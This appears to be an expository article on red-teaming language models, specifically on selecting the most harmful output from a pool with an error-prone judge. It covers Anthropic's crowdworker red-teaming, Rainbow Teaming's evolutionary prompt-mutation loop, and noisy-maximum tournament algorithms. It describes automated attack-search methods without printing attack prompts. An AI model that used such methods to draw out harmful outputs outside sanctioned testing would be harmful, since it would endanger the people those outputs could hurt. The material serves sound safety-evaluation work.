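# Finding a model's most harmful output by pairwise comparison when the judge makes mistakes

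## The task: picking the most harmful output with an unreliable judge

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before an enemy does or a user comes across them by accident. The term spread from military war games to computer security. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI without a background in one of those two fields knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

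People use "red-teaming" to mean different jobs. Microsoft's red team attacks whole products the way a real intruder would. Its *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on more than a hundred products. Narrower red-teaming tests only the language model. Testers write prompts, try the role-play and multi-turn prompting that *Reality Check* (2025) describes, and watch for replies the model should never give. A risk manager interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) likened this to content moderation done before the public sees anything.

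Work of this kind produces many outputs, where an output is one response of the model under test to one prompt. A team that gives the model 300 prompts and keeps ten responses to each has 3,000 outputs. This finite set is the candidate pool. The team now wants to find the most harmful output in the pool, perhaps to decide what to fix first, or perhaps to show whoever must approve a release how harmful the outputs get.

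Evaluators need a standard for "most harmful" before they start searching. For example, they must decide whether a workable recipe for a poison is worse than a guide to stalking a former partner. Severity here means how harmful an output truly is by that standard. Having experts carefully read 3,000 outputs to determine their severity is slow and expensive, so in practice the team relies on a judge, which may be a person in a hurry, a second language model, or a panel of either. The task is difficult because the judge can be wrong.

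### Comparing two outputs or scoring one

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines two ways to use a judge. In direct assessment the judge gives one response an absolute score, and in pairwise comparison it sees two responses and selects one. When the comparison is about harm, the judge selects the more harmful response.

A typical scoring judge is the one that comes with StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests that safety researchers often use. It gives each output 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Five steps are enough to separate harmful outputs from harmless ones, but not to pick the single worst output if forty of them score 1. Finer scales have a different problem because harm has no natural unit, and one reader's 7 may be another's 5. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, give a general reason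 for using comparisons instead: trustworthy absolute feedback can be hard to get, costly or systematically biased, while people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer. *Who can we trust?* (2026), on panels of AI judges, assumes that comparisons tend to be more stable than scores and closer to human judgement.

A single comparison is weak evidence of a real difference between two outputs, because a forced choice always produces a winner, even when the outputs don't differ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly gave the same pairs of responses to two of OpenAI's older and smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The models' own scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on average on a 10-point scale, with no significant difference overall. The models still picked winners when asked to choose, but on many of the pairs with almost equal scores,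 the winner changed when the question was repeated.

### Three meanings of "worst"

Taken strictly, the worst output is the most severe one in the pool. Computer scientists have studied this version longest, as the problem of finding the maximum of a list with noisy comparisons. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) states it in its simplest form. A procedure must find the largest of K items with distinct hidden values, and it can only ask which of two items is larger and get an answer that is sometimes wrong.

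Red teams often don't need the strict version. If two outputs both give detailed instructions for the same crime and are almost equally harmful, it hardly matters which one a red team gets. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, accept any item that would beat the true maximum with probability at least ½ − ε, and call it an ε-maximum. With ε = 0.05, the returned output would lose to the most harmful one at most 55% of the time. *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020) instead seeks an approximately best set of k items, which suits a red team whose experts have time to read ten outputs and would like the worst to be among them.

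The parameter ε measures how well the judge can tell two outputs apart, not how harmful they are. If the judge can barely distinguish a real bomb recipe from a fake one, the fake counts as an ε-maximum, and returning it still satisfies the guarantee.

The public would presumably like to know the worst output that the model could ever produce, but comparisons cannot find it, because they only rank outputs that someone has already collected, and a pool can miss a lot. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave the 313 StrongREJECT requests, with no tricks added, to five safety-trained models. They first took one reply per request, with each model always choosing its most likely next word. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests, or about five. When they drew 10,000 random replies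 to each request from Llama, 74.0% of the requests had at least one harmful reply. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, went from the same 1.6% to 63.9%, so the size of the pool can change which of two models looks safer.

An automated judge labelled the replies there, counting a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. With 10,000 draws per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, at random, would by that alone cause about 63% of requests to be counted as harmful. The true rise may therefore be smaller than it looks. Still, even a perfect judge would have found only the worst of the 313 replies in the first pool, and would not have seen the three million others.

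The literal worst output a model could ever produce is not a very useful target, because a model that picks its words at random gives some tiny probability to almost any text, including texts far worse than anyone will ever see from it. It is more useful to ask how probable bad outputs are. Angell and colleagues calculate that a harm with a one-in-a-million chance per query turns up about once a day in a service that handles a million queries daily. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also work with such probabilities, noting that evaluations use hundreds or thousands of queries while deployment involves billions a day. They define "worst-query risk" as the highest probability, among n queries, that a query draws out a given behaviour. This probability is a property of a prompt, so it can't be measured by comparing finished outputs.

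So a comparison procedure can at best find the most severe output in the pool, or one close to it.

### Error rate, gap and failure probability

The error rate, p, is the probability that the judge wrongly picks the less harmful output in a comparison. In the model of Zhu and colleagues, p is the same for every pair. A judge with p = 0 is always right, and one with p = ½ is no better than a coin flip.

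One output "beats" another when the judge names it as the more harmful. The gap is the distance between the probability that one output beats another and one half. Suppose that A is truly worse than B and the judge picks A 70% of the time. Then p, the probability that the judge is wrong, is 0.3, and the gap is 0.2. The two add up to one half as long as the judge picks the truly worse output more often than not, but estimating them takes different information. A team can estimate the gap by asking the judge about the same pair many times and counting its answers, provided each answer is independent of the others. To estimate p, the team must also know which output really is worse, which it can't learn from the judge's answers alone.

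Both quantities describe a single comparison, whereas the failure probability, δ, is the accepted chance that the whole search returns the wrong output. A search with δ = 0.05 must return the right one at least 95% of the time. Small errors in single comparisons can add up to a large δ. Suppose eight outputs compete in a knockout tournament with one comparison per match, and the judge errs with probability p = 0.1. The worst output has to win three matches in a row, which happens with probability 0.9³, or 73%. With 1,024 outputs it has to win ten, and the chance drops to 35%. Repeating each match lowers δ, but the number of extra comparisons needed depends on the gap.

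### The Bradley–Terry model

A constant p is convenient but unrealistic. Anyone can tell a bomb recipe from a mild insult, and hardly anyone can reliably rank two similar bomb recipes. The standard way to express this is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It gives each output i a severity sᵢ and makes the probability of a verdict depend on the difference between two severities, through the logistic function:

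P(i judged worse than j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Suppose the request was for a deceptive email to get people's banking details. Output A is a finished email in a bank's name, with a severity of 3. Output B is a paragraph of general remarks on how such emails create urgency, with a severity of 2. The difference is 1, so the judge picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. For this pair, p is 0.27 and the gap is 0.23. If B were instead a finished email, slightly clumsier than A and with a severity of 2.8, the judge would pick A only 55% of the time, and the gap would shrink to 0.05. At a difference of 4, the judge would be right 98% of the time. L. L. Thurstone proposed an older version of this model in 1927, with normally distributed noise, and it behaves in much the same way.

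Judges also differ in sharpness. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, multiply the difference in the formula by a factor for each judge; a factor of 1 gives the classic model. They rank whole models, but the formula also works for outputs. In the first example, a judge with a factor of 2 would pick A over B 88% of the time, and one with a factor of 0.5 only 62%. Xu and colleagues warn that a judge with a high factor is sensitive to the scale that the fitted ranking describes, but not necessarily correct. If a judge consistently mistakes fluent writing for dangerous writing, the scale will measure fluency.

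The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between severities, so adding 10 to every severity doesn't change the win probabilities. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether the worst output is harmful at all, and even a pool of 300 polite refusals would have a winner. The formula also implies that the most severe output beats every other one more than half the time, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. Real judges may not follow this pattern. Saad and colleagues drop the formula and assume only that a Condorcet winner exists. When there is none, researchers have several competing definitions of "best".

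*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that when an AI judge answers inconsistently on close pairs, it is behaving as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and that such errors do little damage to a ranking as a whole. In a simulation and on two sets of human-rated texts, the usual consistency checks correlated only weakly with how accurately a judge ranks. The argument seems right for rankings, and for a red team that only needs an output near the top. It is less reassuring for a team that needs the single most harmful output, because its result may depend on one close pair.

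### Independent and persistent errors

Asking a judge the same question several times helps if its errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one answer makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely. Opticians rely on this when they ask a patient to compare the same two lenses again, in case the patient blinked and answered wrongly the first time. For outputs A and B above, where p is 0.27, the majority of three independent answers is right 82% of the time, and the majority of about a hundred is almost certain to be right.

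Rome lies further north than New York, but many people believe the opposite because New York's winters are colder. Someone who believes this will give the same wrong answer each time, so repeating the question doesn't help. This is a persistent error, a mistake that the judge repeats whenever it sees the same pair. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, associate independent errors with a crowd in which each person casts a vote and persistent errors with a single human judge. But a crowd helps only if its members err independently, and they might all share the same mistaken belief about Rome.

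Jamieson and Nowak observe that when errors are persistent and two rankings differ in only one pair, no procedure can tell them apart with probability above 1 − p. If the error probability p is 0.1 for every pair, no procedure can distinguish the worst output from the runner-up with more than 90% reliability, whatever the budget. Perfect sorting is therefore impossible under such errors, so Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, aim for an order in which no item is far from its true position.

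Real judges make both kinds of mistake. The flipped verdicts in *The Coin Flip Judge?* show that at least some of the noise in AI judges changes each time they are asked. Consistent answers are only weak evidence of accuracy, because a model run with its randomness switched off will give nearly the same answer each time, whether or not it is correct.

### What to do with a judge that errs

Researchers have proposed four ways to deal with the judge's mistakes. The first is to repeat each comparison and take the majority result, so that mistakes are outvoted. The second is to have the judge score each output separately, which takes only one judgement per output and can show when two outputs are nearly tied. The third is to collect some trusted labels from human experts, on the grounds that repetition doesn't remove persistent errors and can make a ranking "more confidently wrong", as Xu and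 colleagues put it. The fourth is to estimate how often the model's outputs exceed some high, rarely reached level of harm, instead of searching for the worst output.

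## How red-teaming uses comparisons of harm

A team can fill its candidate pool first and judge it afterwards. Many red teams do both at once, so that each judgement affects which outputs they collect next. They run a loop:

1. Give the model under test some prompts and collect its outputs.
2. Show a judge two of the outputs and ask which is more harmful.
3. Keep the winner, together with the prompt that produced it, and drop the loser.
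4. Vary the surviving prompts to make new ones.
5. Start again with the new prompts.

*PersonaTeaming* (2025) describes varying a set of starting prompts as a common way to automate red-teaming. Each round builds on the prompts that worked in the previous round, so the process can reach outputs that a fixed list of prompts would miss. But the judge's mistakes also carry over into later rounds.

### People choosing the worse of two replies

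Anthropic ran an early version of this loop with people as judges. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), it asked 324 crowdworkers in the United States to chat with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. Because the model's replies vary at random, showing two gave workers twice as many chances to catch a bad one. Anthropic also used the choices as training data.

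Ganguli and colleagues let each worker decide what "harmful" meant, because they considered the concept too complex and subjective to define. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the 38,961 attacks, so the standard of severity was largely theirs. The team also asked workers to rate how harmful the replies were, but saw no clear signal in the ratings and left them out. This slightly favours comparisons, but the team reported it only in a footnote, without numbers.

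Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the same kind of choices to train a safer assistant. Each conversation continued from the reply the worker had chosen, so it moved towards worse replies over about four choices. Their first dataset contains 42,000 red-team comparisons. Workers could also indicate how strong their preference was, and Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences. Discarding them makes sense for training, but not for finding the single worst output, which may depend on a close comparison.

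From these choices Anthropic trained a preference model, a language model that reads one reply and scores it. Training adjusts the scores until the differences between them predict which reply the workers chose, through the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Once trained, the preference model can score a new reply on its own. Ganguli and colleagues used it to filter the assistant's replies. The assistant wrote 16, and the worker saw only the two that the model scored as least harmful. They also summarized each conversation by the score of its worst reply. This comes close to picking the most harmful output from a pool, except that a model trained on comparisons picks it. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, assistants trained on both helpfulness and harm choices were significantly more harmless than assistants trained on helpfulness alone.

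The crowdworkers' choices were noisy. Bai and colleagues compared their own judgements with the workers' on about 320 pairs and agreed on about 63% of them, where coin flips would give 50%. If the researchers were always right, the workers were wrong about 37% of the time. If both groups erred equally often and independently, each was wrong about 25% of the time, since 0.75² + 0.25² is roughly 0.63. The 63% figure isn't specific to harm, because more than two thirds of the dataset's comparisons were about helpfulness. Bai and colleagues also suspect that they drew a poor sample.

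Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement on a different question, how well an attack had succeeded. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.32 with the attacker's own rating included. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. Some of the disagreement may come from lack of knowledge, since the researchers weren't sure that crowdworkers knew enough about weapons or chemistry to judge how harmful a set of instructions was.

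### Rainbow Teaming

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) notes that some testers with limited time kept attacking the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in automated search, which can keep selecting one family of attacks when it rewards a single harmfulness score.

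*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid, called an archive, to keep one very successful family of attacks from taking over the search. The grid crosses ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, with ten attack styles, which are ways of wording a prompt. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt and the output it produced. A prompt about fraud competes only with other fraud prompts in the same style.

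To make a new prompt, the program picks an existing prompt from the archive and a different cell, and a language model rewrites the prompt to suit that cell. The program discards the rewrite if it is too similar to the original, which happens about 24% of the time, and otherwise passes it to the model under test. If the cell is empty, the program stores the new prompt there. If not, a judge model compares the new output (the challenger) with the output already stored there (the incumbent), and the program keeps the prompt that produced the more harmful output.

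The judge was Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023. It received more guidance than Anthropic's crowdworkers had. Under that guidance, for example, step-by-step instructions for a crime make an output more harmful, while a refusal or a suggestion of ethical alternatives makes it less harmful. The judge saw only the outputs, not the prompts. This keeps a refusal from being judged more harmful because its prompt was shocking, but it also means the judge can't tell whether a one-word "yes" is harmless or terrible.

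AI judges tend to favour an output because of its place in the list. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore have the judge compare each pair four times, twice in each order, and take the majority. A judge that always picks whichever output comes first would split its votes two against two. A challenger has to win to take the cell, so a tie presumably leaves the incumbent in place. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which is about choosing the best solution to a problem rather than about harm, uses one comparison in each order and picks a winner at random if the two answers disagree. That rule would work badly in a loop, because the incumbent would lose its place half the time whenever the judge's answers disagreed. The drawback of asking four times is that judging takes four of the seven model calls that each new prompt needs.

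The paper reports how often people agreed with the two models that measured the results of the search, GPT-4 and Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard, but not how often they agreed with the judge that chose the winners. Four of the researchers labelled 100 outputs as safe or unsafe. They agreed with each other 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81% of the time and with Llama Guard 78% of the time. Telling safe from unsafe is also easier than telling which of two unsafe outputs is worse, so these figures can't be used as the error rate of the comparisons. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found only low to moderate agreement between people and large models when both ranked outputs by harmfulness.

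GPT-4 labeled Llama 2-chat 7B's outputs unsafe for about 92% of the prompts in the final archive. Llama 2-chat 7B was one of the models under test. This is a good result for a search meant to find many different failures. It doesn't show that each cell ended up with the worst output it had ever held, because any unsafe output counts as a success, even the tenth worst.

### Comparing and scoring in the same loop

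Samvelyan and colleagues give two reasons for comparing outputs instead of scoring them. First, earlier work on chatbots by Zheng and colleagues found that AI judges agree with people more often when they compare. Second, scores have a maximum, such as 1 in StrongREJECT, and no challenger can replace an incumbent that has reached it.

One test of this used Llama Guard's estimate of the probability that an output is unsafe instead of the comparing judge. A challenger replaced the cell's current entry if its estimate was higher. This version did better than the original when Llama Guard evaluated the results but worse when GPT-4 did, so the search had apparently overfitted to Llama Guard's estimates. Those estimates also soon reached the maximum of 1, and the archive almost stopped changing, whereas with the comparing judge it kept changing to the end.

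The first result is fair evidence against using one classifier both to steer a search and to score its results. It is weaker evidence about comparison itself, because the two versions used different models as judges. A cleaner test would use Llama 2 70B as the judge in both versions.

The archive's continued changes are even weaker evidence. Samvelyan and colleagues read them as steady improvement, but a judge that must always pick one of two outputs can keep an archive changing even when its outputs aren't becoming more harmful. A judge that voted at random would give the challenger at least three of four votes 31% of the time. Some of the late replacements were probably real improvements and others noise, but counting the replacements doesn't distinguish between them.

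There is evidence of the ceiling problem outside red-teaming. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an AI judge scored four candidate answers at a time, and in 99% of cases the top answer tied with at least one other. When asked to compare two tied answers directly, the judge picked one as better in many of the pairs. These answers were ordinary, not harmful, but a red-teaming loop that has already found many very harmful outputs would face the same ties at the top of the scale.

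### Scores and labels in newer systems

Newer red-teaming systems have mostly replaced comparisons with scores or labels. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps Rainbow Teaming's grid but allows many prompts in each cell, which would require many more comparisons. Checking ten new prompts against twenty stored ones takes 200 comparisons, whereas scoring the new ones takes ten judgements. RainbowPlus therefore has a judge classify each output as safe or unsafe, turns the result into a score, and stores every prompt that scores above a threshold. *RedTWIZ* (2025) also uses a grid of 100 cells and gives each conversation a score from 0 to 1. It cites Rainbow Teaming for the score, although Rainbow Teaming used its score only to decide which cells to work on next and chose winners by comparison.

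*AgenticRed* (2026) evolves whole red-teaming programs and keeps the ones that perform best on a benchmark. In *ACEA* (2026), where one AI system attacks and another defends, a judge model scores every round on harmfulness and four other qualities. If the testers have specified in advance what text would prove that an attack worked, a simple text match decides the outcome instead of the judge.

Systems that test AI agents, which act through other software, tend to use labels, probably because the main question is whether the agent did the harmful thing at all. *AgentRedBench* (2026) sorts attempts into success, partial success and failure, and a second judge model gave the same label as the first to 89.3% of 178 attempts. But judges can still disagree when they use labels. In *X-AgentRed* (2026), one judge found harm in 46.0% of the scenarios for GPT-5.6 Sol, and another found it in 23.6%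 of the same scenarios.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents Rainbow Teaming again and keeps a preference judge as one of its three parts. Otherwise, comparisons seem to be more common outside red-teaming. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) uses much the same loop to solve programming problems. It compares each candidate solution with four others drawn at random, fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the results, and only then decides which solutions to keep and vary. A good solution that loses one comparison by bad luck can still rank first, whereas in Rainbow Teaming one loss is enough to remove an incumbent.

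### What a false win does to the search

If the judge picks the wrong output when comparing two from a finished pool, the more harmful one is still in the pool, and the team can find it later by checking again. In a loop that keeps one output per cell, a false win deletes the more harmful output from the archive. Later challengers then have to beat the false winner, and the loop makes new prompts from it.

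A small example shows how much this matters even with a good judge. It has a single cell and a judge that follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with one vote per challenge and independent errors. Of the new outputs, 90% are refusals (severity 0), 9% are vague help (severity 2) and 1% are full instructions for a crime (severity 5). The judge correctly picks full instructions over a refusal 99.3% of the time, and over vague help 95.3% of the time.

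| New output | Share of challengers | Severity | Share of time in the cell, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90% | 0 | 30% |
| Vague help | 9% | 2 | 22% |
| Full instructions | 1% | 5 | 49% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.) The cell holds full instructions only about half the time, whether the loop runs for a thousand rounds or a million. Milder challengers rarely win, but they are so common that, when the cell holds full instructions, one replaces them about once in 97 rounds. New full instructions turn up to take the cell back only about once in 100 rounds. In the long run, each kind of output holds the cell for a share of the time proportional to g·e^s, where g is its share of the challengers and s is its severity. More rounds don't help, because each one gives the judge another chance to make a mistake as well as giving the search another chance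 to succeed.

Rainbow Teaming runs for 2,000 iterations with at least 16 new prompts in each, or about 240 challengers per cell after the similarity filter. With the error rates above and single votes, an output with full instructions would have only an 8% chance of getting through 240 challenges without losing to something milder. With four votes whose errors are independent, the same output would lose the cell about once in 26,000 rounds. Extra votes don't help against persistent errors. If the judge always overrates a harmless output, that output will take the cell and keep it, because more harmful outputs lose to it every time. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns of this danger in searches that use automated graders, which may find weaknesses in the grader instead of the model.

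Unlike the example, a real loop builds new prompts from its winners, so a false win redirects the search. Rainbow Teaming draws the prompts it rewrites evenly from the archive, so a false winner serves as the starting point for a new prompt about once every six iterations, and the new prompt goes to some other cell. Samvelyan and colleagues found evidence that good starting points matter. When they searched for trivia questions a model would get wrong, starting from stored questions filled 97% of the archive with an average quality of 0.91 out of 1, while writing each question from scratch filled 90% with an average of 0.79. A loop that replaces its best prompts because of false wins loses part of that advantage.

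A false win does little damage when the two outputs are almost equally harmful. The damage is also limited because each false win affects only one of the grid's 100 cells. Rainbow Teaming partly corrects false wins by sending more challengers to cells with a low Llama Guard score, so a harmless output that won by mistake will soon be challenged again, provided that Llama Guard scores it low. But if Llama Guard gives a very harmful output too low a score, the same rule sends that output more challengers and makes it more likely to be replaced.

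The simplest protection is to delete nothing. Text takes up very little space, and a team that logs every output can search the whole log at the end, as it would any other pool. RainbowPlus does part of this by keeping every prompt above its threshold, so a mistaken "unsafe" adds an unneeded prompt but doesn't remove any others. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest using earlier versions of the archive as a source of extra prompts, which would recover some of the lost ones. But a log can't recover the outputs that the loop would have found if it had kept the right prompt.

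## The case for repeating comparisons

The case for repeating comparisons rests on a mathematical result. If the judge beats chance by a fixed margin and its errors are independent, a team can repeat comparisons to find the most harmful output in the pool as reliably as it wants, and the number of comparisons needed grows only in proportion to the size of the pool.

### A bracket of eight outputs

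The earlier knockout tournament, or bracket, of eight outputs has seven matches: four in the first round, two in the second and a final. If the judge errs with probability p = 0.3 on every pair and each match gets one vote, the worst output wins its three matches with probability 0.7³, or about 34%. Picking an output at random would succeed 12.5% of the time.

With three votes per match, the majority is right if all three votes are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). The chance of a correct majority is therefore 0.784, and the chance of three in a row is 0.784³, or about 48%. The same calculation with more votes per match gives the rest of the table.

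| Votes per match | Chance that a match goes right | Chance that the worst output wins | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 34% | 7 |
| 3 | 78% | 48% | 21 |
| 21 | 97.4% | 92% | 147 |
| 27 | 98.6% | 96% | 189 |

The four matches that don't involve the worst output don't affect its chances, because p is the same against every opponent. This matters a lot in larger pools.

Researchers already run brackets like this with AI judges, though not always with repeated votes. In *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025), a language model compares answers to a question in random pairs and scores both, and only the winners advance to the next round. An answer's final grade is the average of all its scores.

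### How quickly a majority becomes reliable

The chance that a majority is wrong shrinks exponentially with the number of votes, and a short argument shows how fast. If each wrong vote has weight t = √((1−p)/p) and each right vote has weight 1/t, then the product of all r weights is at least 1 whenever at least half of the votes are wrong. So the probability that the majority fails is at most the average value of this product.

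Because the votes are independent, this average equals the average weight of one vote, raised to the power r. The average weight of one vote is

p·t + (1−p)/t = 2√(p(1−p)) = √(1 − 4·gap²),

where the last step uses p = ½ − gap. Since 1 − x is never more than e^−x, the square root is at most e^(−2·gap²), and therefore

P(majority of r votes is wrong) ≤ exp(−2r·gap²).

To push the risk in one match below some level ε, a team needs at most ln(1/ε)/(2·gap²) votes. Each tenfold cut in the risk adds only a fixed number of votes, but a small gap requires many more, because the number of votes grows with the gap's inverse square. A judge that is right 55% of the time needs 16 times as many votes as one that is right 70% of the time.

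The bound never understates the risk, but it can greatly overstate it. For 21 votes at p = 0.3, it gives 19%, while the true risk is 2.6%. A team that used the bound to plan the eight-output bracket for 95% reliability would collect 53 votes per match, about twice as many as it needs.

### Why the cost per output need not grow with the pool

An infallible judge can find the most harmful of n outputs in n − 1 comparisons. In *Computing with Noisy Information*, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) begin with the obvious way to protect such a search from mistakes, which is to repeat every comparison until all the results are probably right. To keep the total risk of a mistake to δ across about n results, each result may be wrong with a probability of only δ/n. Each comparison must then be repeated a number of times proportional to ln(n/δ), so the whole search takes on the order of n·ln(n/δ)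 comparisons, and the number needed per output grows with the pool.

For some searches this extra factor is unavoidable. One example is a search that compares each output in turn with the worst one found so far, as Rainbow Teaming does within a cell. If the true worst output comes first in a pool of 1,000, it has to win all 999 comparisons, so each one must be very reliable.

A bracket for 1,000 outputs has 999 matches, but the worst output plays at most ten of them, and mistakes in the others can't eliminate it. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, apply this to brackets in which an AI judge chooses among solutions to a problem. With r votes in every match, they bound the risk that mistakes eliminate the solution that should win by the number of rounds times exp(−2r·gap²). The number of votes per match needed to keep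 this risk below a given level therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which itself grows with the logarithm of n, the number of outputs.

Feige and colleagues remove even this remainder by giving later rounds more votes. In their schedule, outputs play one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third and so on, which they liken to the NBA championship. To reach a small δ, they multiply all these numbers by a factor b proportional to ln(1/δ). Round i has about n/2^i matches of (2i − 1)·b votes each, so the total is

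n·b·(1/2 + 3/4 + 5/8 + 7/16 + …) = 3·n·b.

The number of matches halves each round, faster than the votes per match grow, so the sum stays finite however many rounds there are. The later rounds also add little risk. If the worst output's risk of elimination is at most x in the first round, it is at most x³ in the second and x⁵ in the third. With x = 0.05, all the rounds after the first together add about 0.0001.

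The eight-output bracket shows the same effect on a small scale. Adding one vote per match takes four more comparisons in the first round but one more in the final. Using 17 votes per match in the first round, 23 in the semifinals and 33 in the final takes 147 comparisons, the same as using 21 in every match, and raises the worst output's chance of winning from 92.3% to 93.2%.

That is a small gain, and for pools of realistic size the 1-3-5 schedule adds votes too quickly. With 1,000 outputs, p = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, the majority bound gives about 67,000 comparisons with equal votes in every round and about 113,000 with the 1-3-5 schedule. A gentler schedule, which starts at about 46 votes and adds about nine per round, needs about 55,000. It allows a risk of δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second and so on, and its total number of comparisons also grows linearly with n. The result of Feige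 and colleagues is about how the number of comparisons grows, so a red team shouldn't copy their schedule literally.

Feige and colleagues prove that sorting the whole pool takes on the order of n·log(n/δ) comparisons, while finding the k worst outputs takes on the order of n·log(k/δ) as long as k is at most half the pool. A team whose experts will read only the worst ten outputs would therefore waste comparisons by sorting all 3,000.

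### When any very harmful output will do

Repetition is needed mainly because the target is a single output. In a pool of 1,024 with one vote per match and p = 0.3, the worst output wins ten matches in a row only 2.8% of the time. But suppose that a tenth of the outputs contain full instructions for a crime, and the team would be content with any of these. The winner of a match contains full instructions if both outputs did, or if only one did and the judge chose correctly. If their share before a round is q, their share afterwards is

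q² + 2q(1−q)·0.7 = q + 0.4·q(1−q).

The share of outputs with full instructions rises from 10% to 14% after one round, 40% after five and 85% after ten. A tournament of 1,023 matches, with one vote each, therefore returns an output with full instructions about 85% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, the success rate approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows, even with a fixed number of votes per match. Their result requires the judge to beat chance whenever only one of the two outputs has full instructions, but the judge can guess at random when both do or neither does.

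### Stopping early

Fixed-length matches waste votes on results that are already clear. A better rule is to keep asking the judge until one output leads by k votes. At p = 0.3, a vote for A multiplies the odds that A is more harmful by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a vote for B divides them by the same number. A lead of five gives odds of (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, so the risk of error is 1.4%. Reaching this lead takes about 12 votes on average, whereas a fixed majority needs 27 for the same reliability. The eight-output bracket would then find the most harmful output 96% of the time with about 85 comparisons instead of 189.

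To choose the lead, the team needs to know the judge's error rate p, or at least an upper bound on it. If errors are independent and p is the same for every pair, the team can estimate p from repeated answers. Two votes on the same pair agree with probability p² + (1−p)², which is 58% for p = 0.3. A team that sees 58% agreement can therefore infer an error rate of 0.3, assuming the judge is right more than half the time. Persistent errors would make this estimate too low.

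### The smallest possible number of comparisons

The average evidence in one vote determines how many comparisons any procedure needs. On a logarithmic scale, a right vote moves the odds forward by ln((1−p)/p) and a wrong vote moves them back by the same amount. Right votes outnumber wrong ones by a share of 1 − 2p, so the average progress per vote is

D(p‖1−p) = (1−2p)·ln((1−p)/p).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability p and one that lands heads with probability 1 − p. It is 1.76 for p = 0.1, 0.34 for p = 0.3 and 0.02 for p = 0.45. When p is close to ½, it is roughly 8·gap².

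Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, prove that finding the worst of n outputs takes about

n·ln(1/δ) / D(p‖1−p)

comparisons, and that no procedure can do substantially better. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,700 comparisons at p = 0.1, 8,800 at p = 0.3 and 149,000 at p = 0.45.

The theorem gives the average number of comparisons on the hardest pool, so a single run may take more. It assumes that p is known and the same for every pair. It is exact only in the limit, as the pool grows and δ goes to zero, and 0.05 is not very close to zero. For a fixed δ, Zhu and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound of (n−1)·ln(1/(4δ))/D. At δ = 0.05 this is about 54% of the main formula, or 4,700 comparisons instead of 8,800 at p = 0.3.

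The algorithm comes close to the formula by comparing most outputs with only one other output. It draws a small random sample from the pool, about one output in seven when n = 1,000, and runs a tournament to find the worst output in the sample, which becomes the reference. It then compares every output outside the sample with the reference until the risk of error falls to δ, discards those that lose, and runs a second tournament among the rest. The two tournaments involve a shrinking share of the pool as n grows, so the comparisons they add eventually become negligible, but they are still significant at n = 1,000.

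The next table compares ways to find the worst of 1,000 outputs with 95% reliability at p = 0.3. The early-stopping bracket requires a lead of five votes in its first two rounds and seven votes in the other eight rounds.

| Method | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Bracket, 39 votes in every match | 39,000 |
| One current worst output against all challengers, stopping early | about 30,000 |
| Bracket, stopping early | about 13,400 |
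| Formula for the limit | 8,800 |
| Proven minimum | 4,700 |

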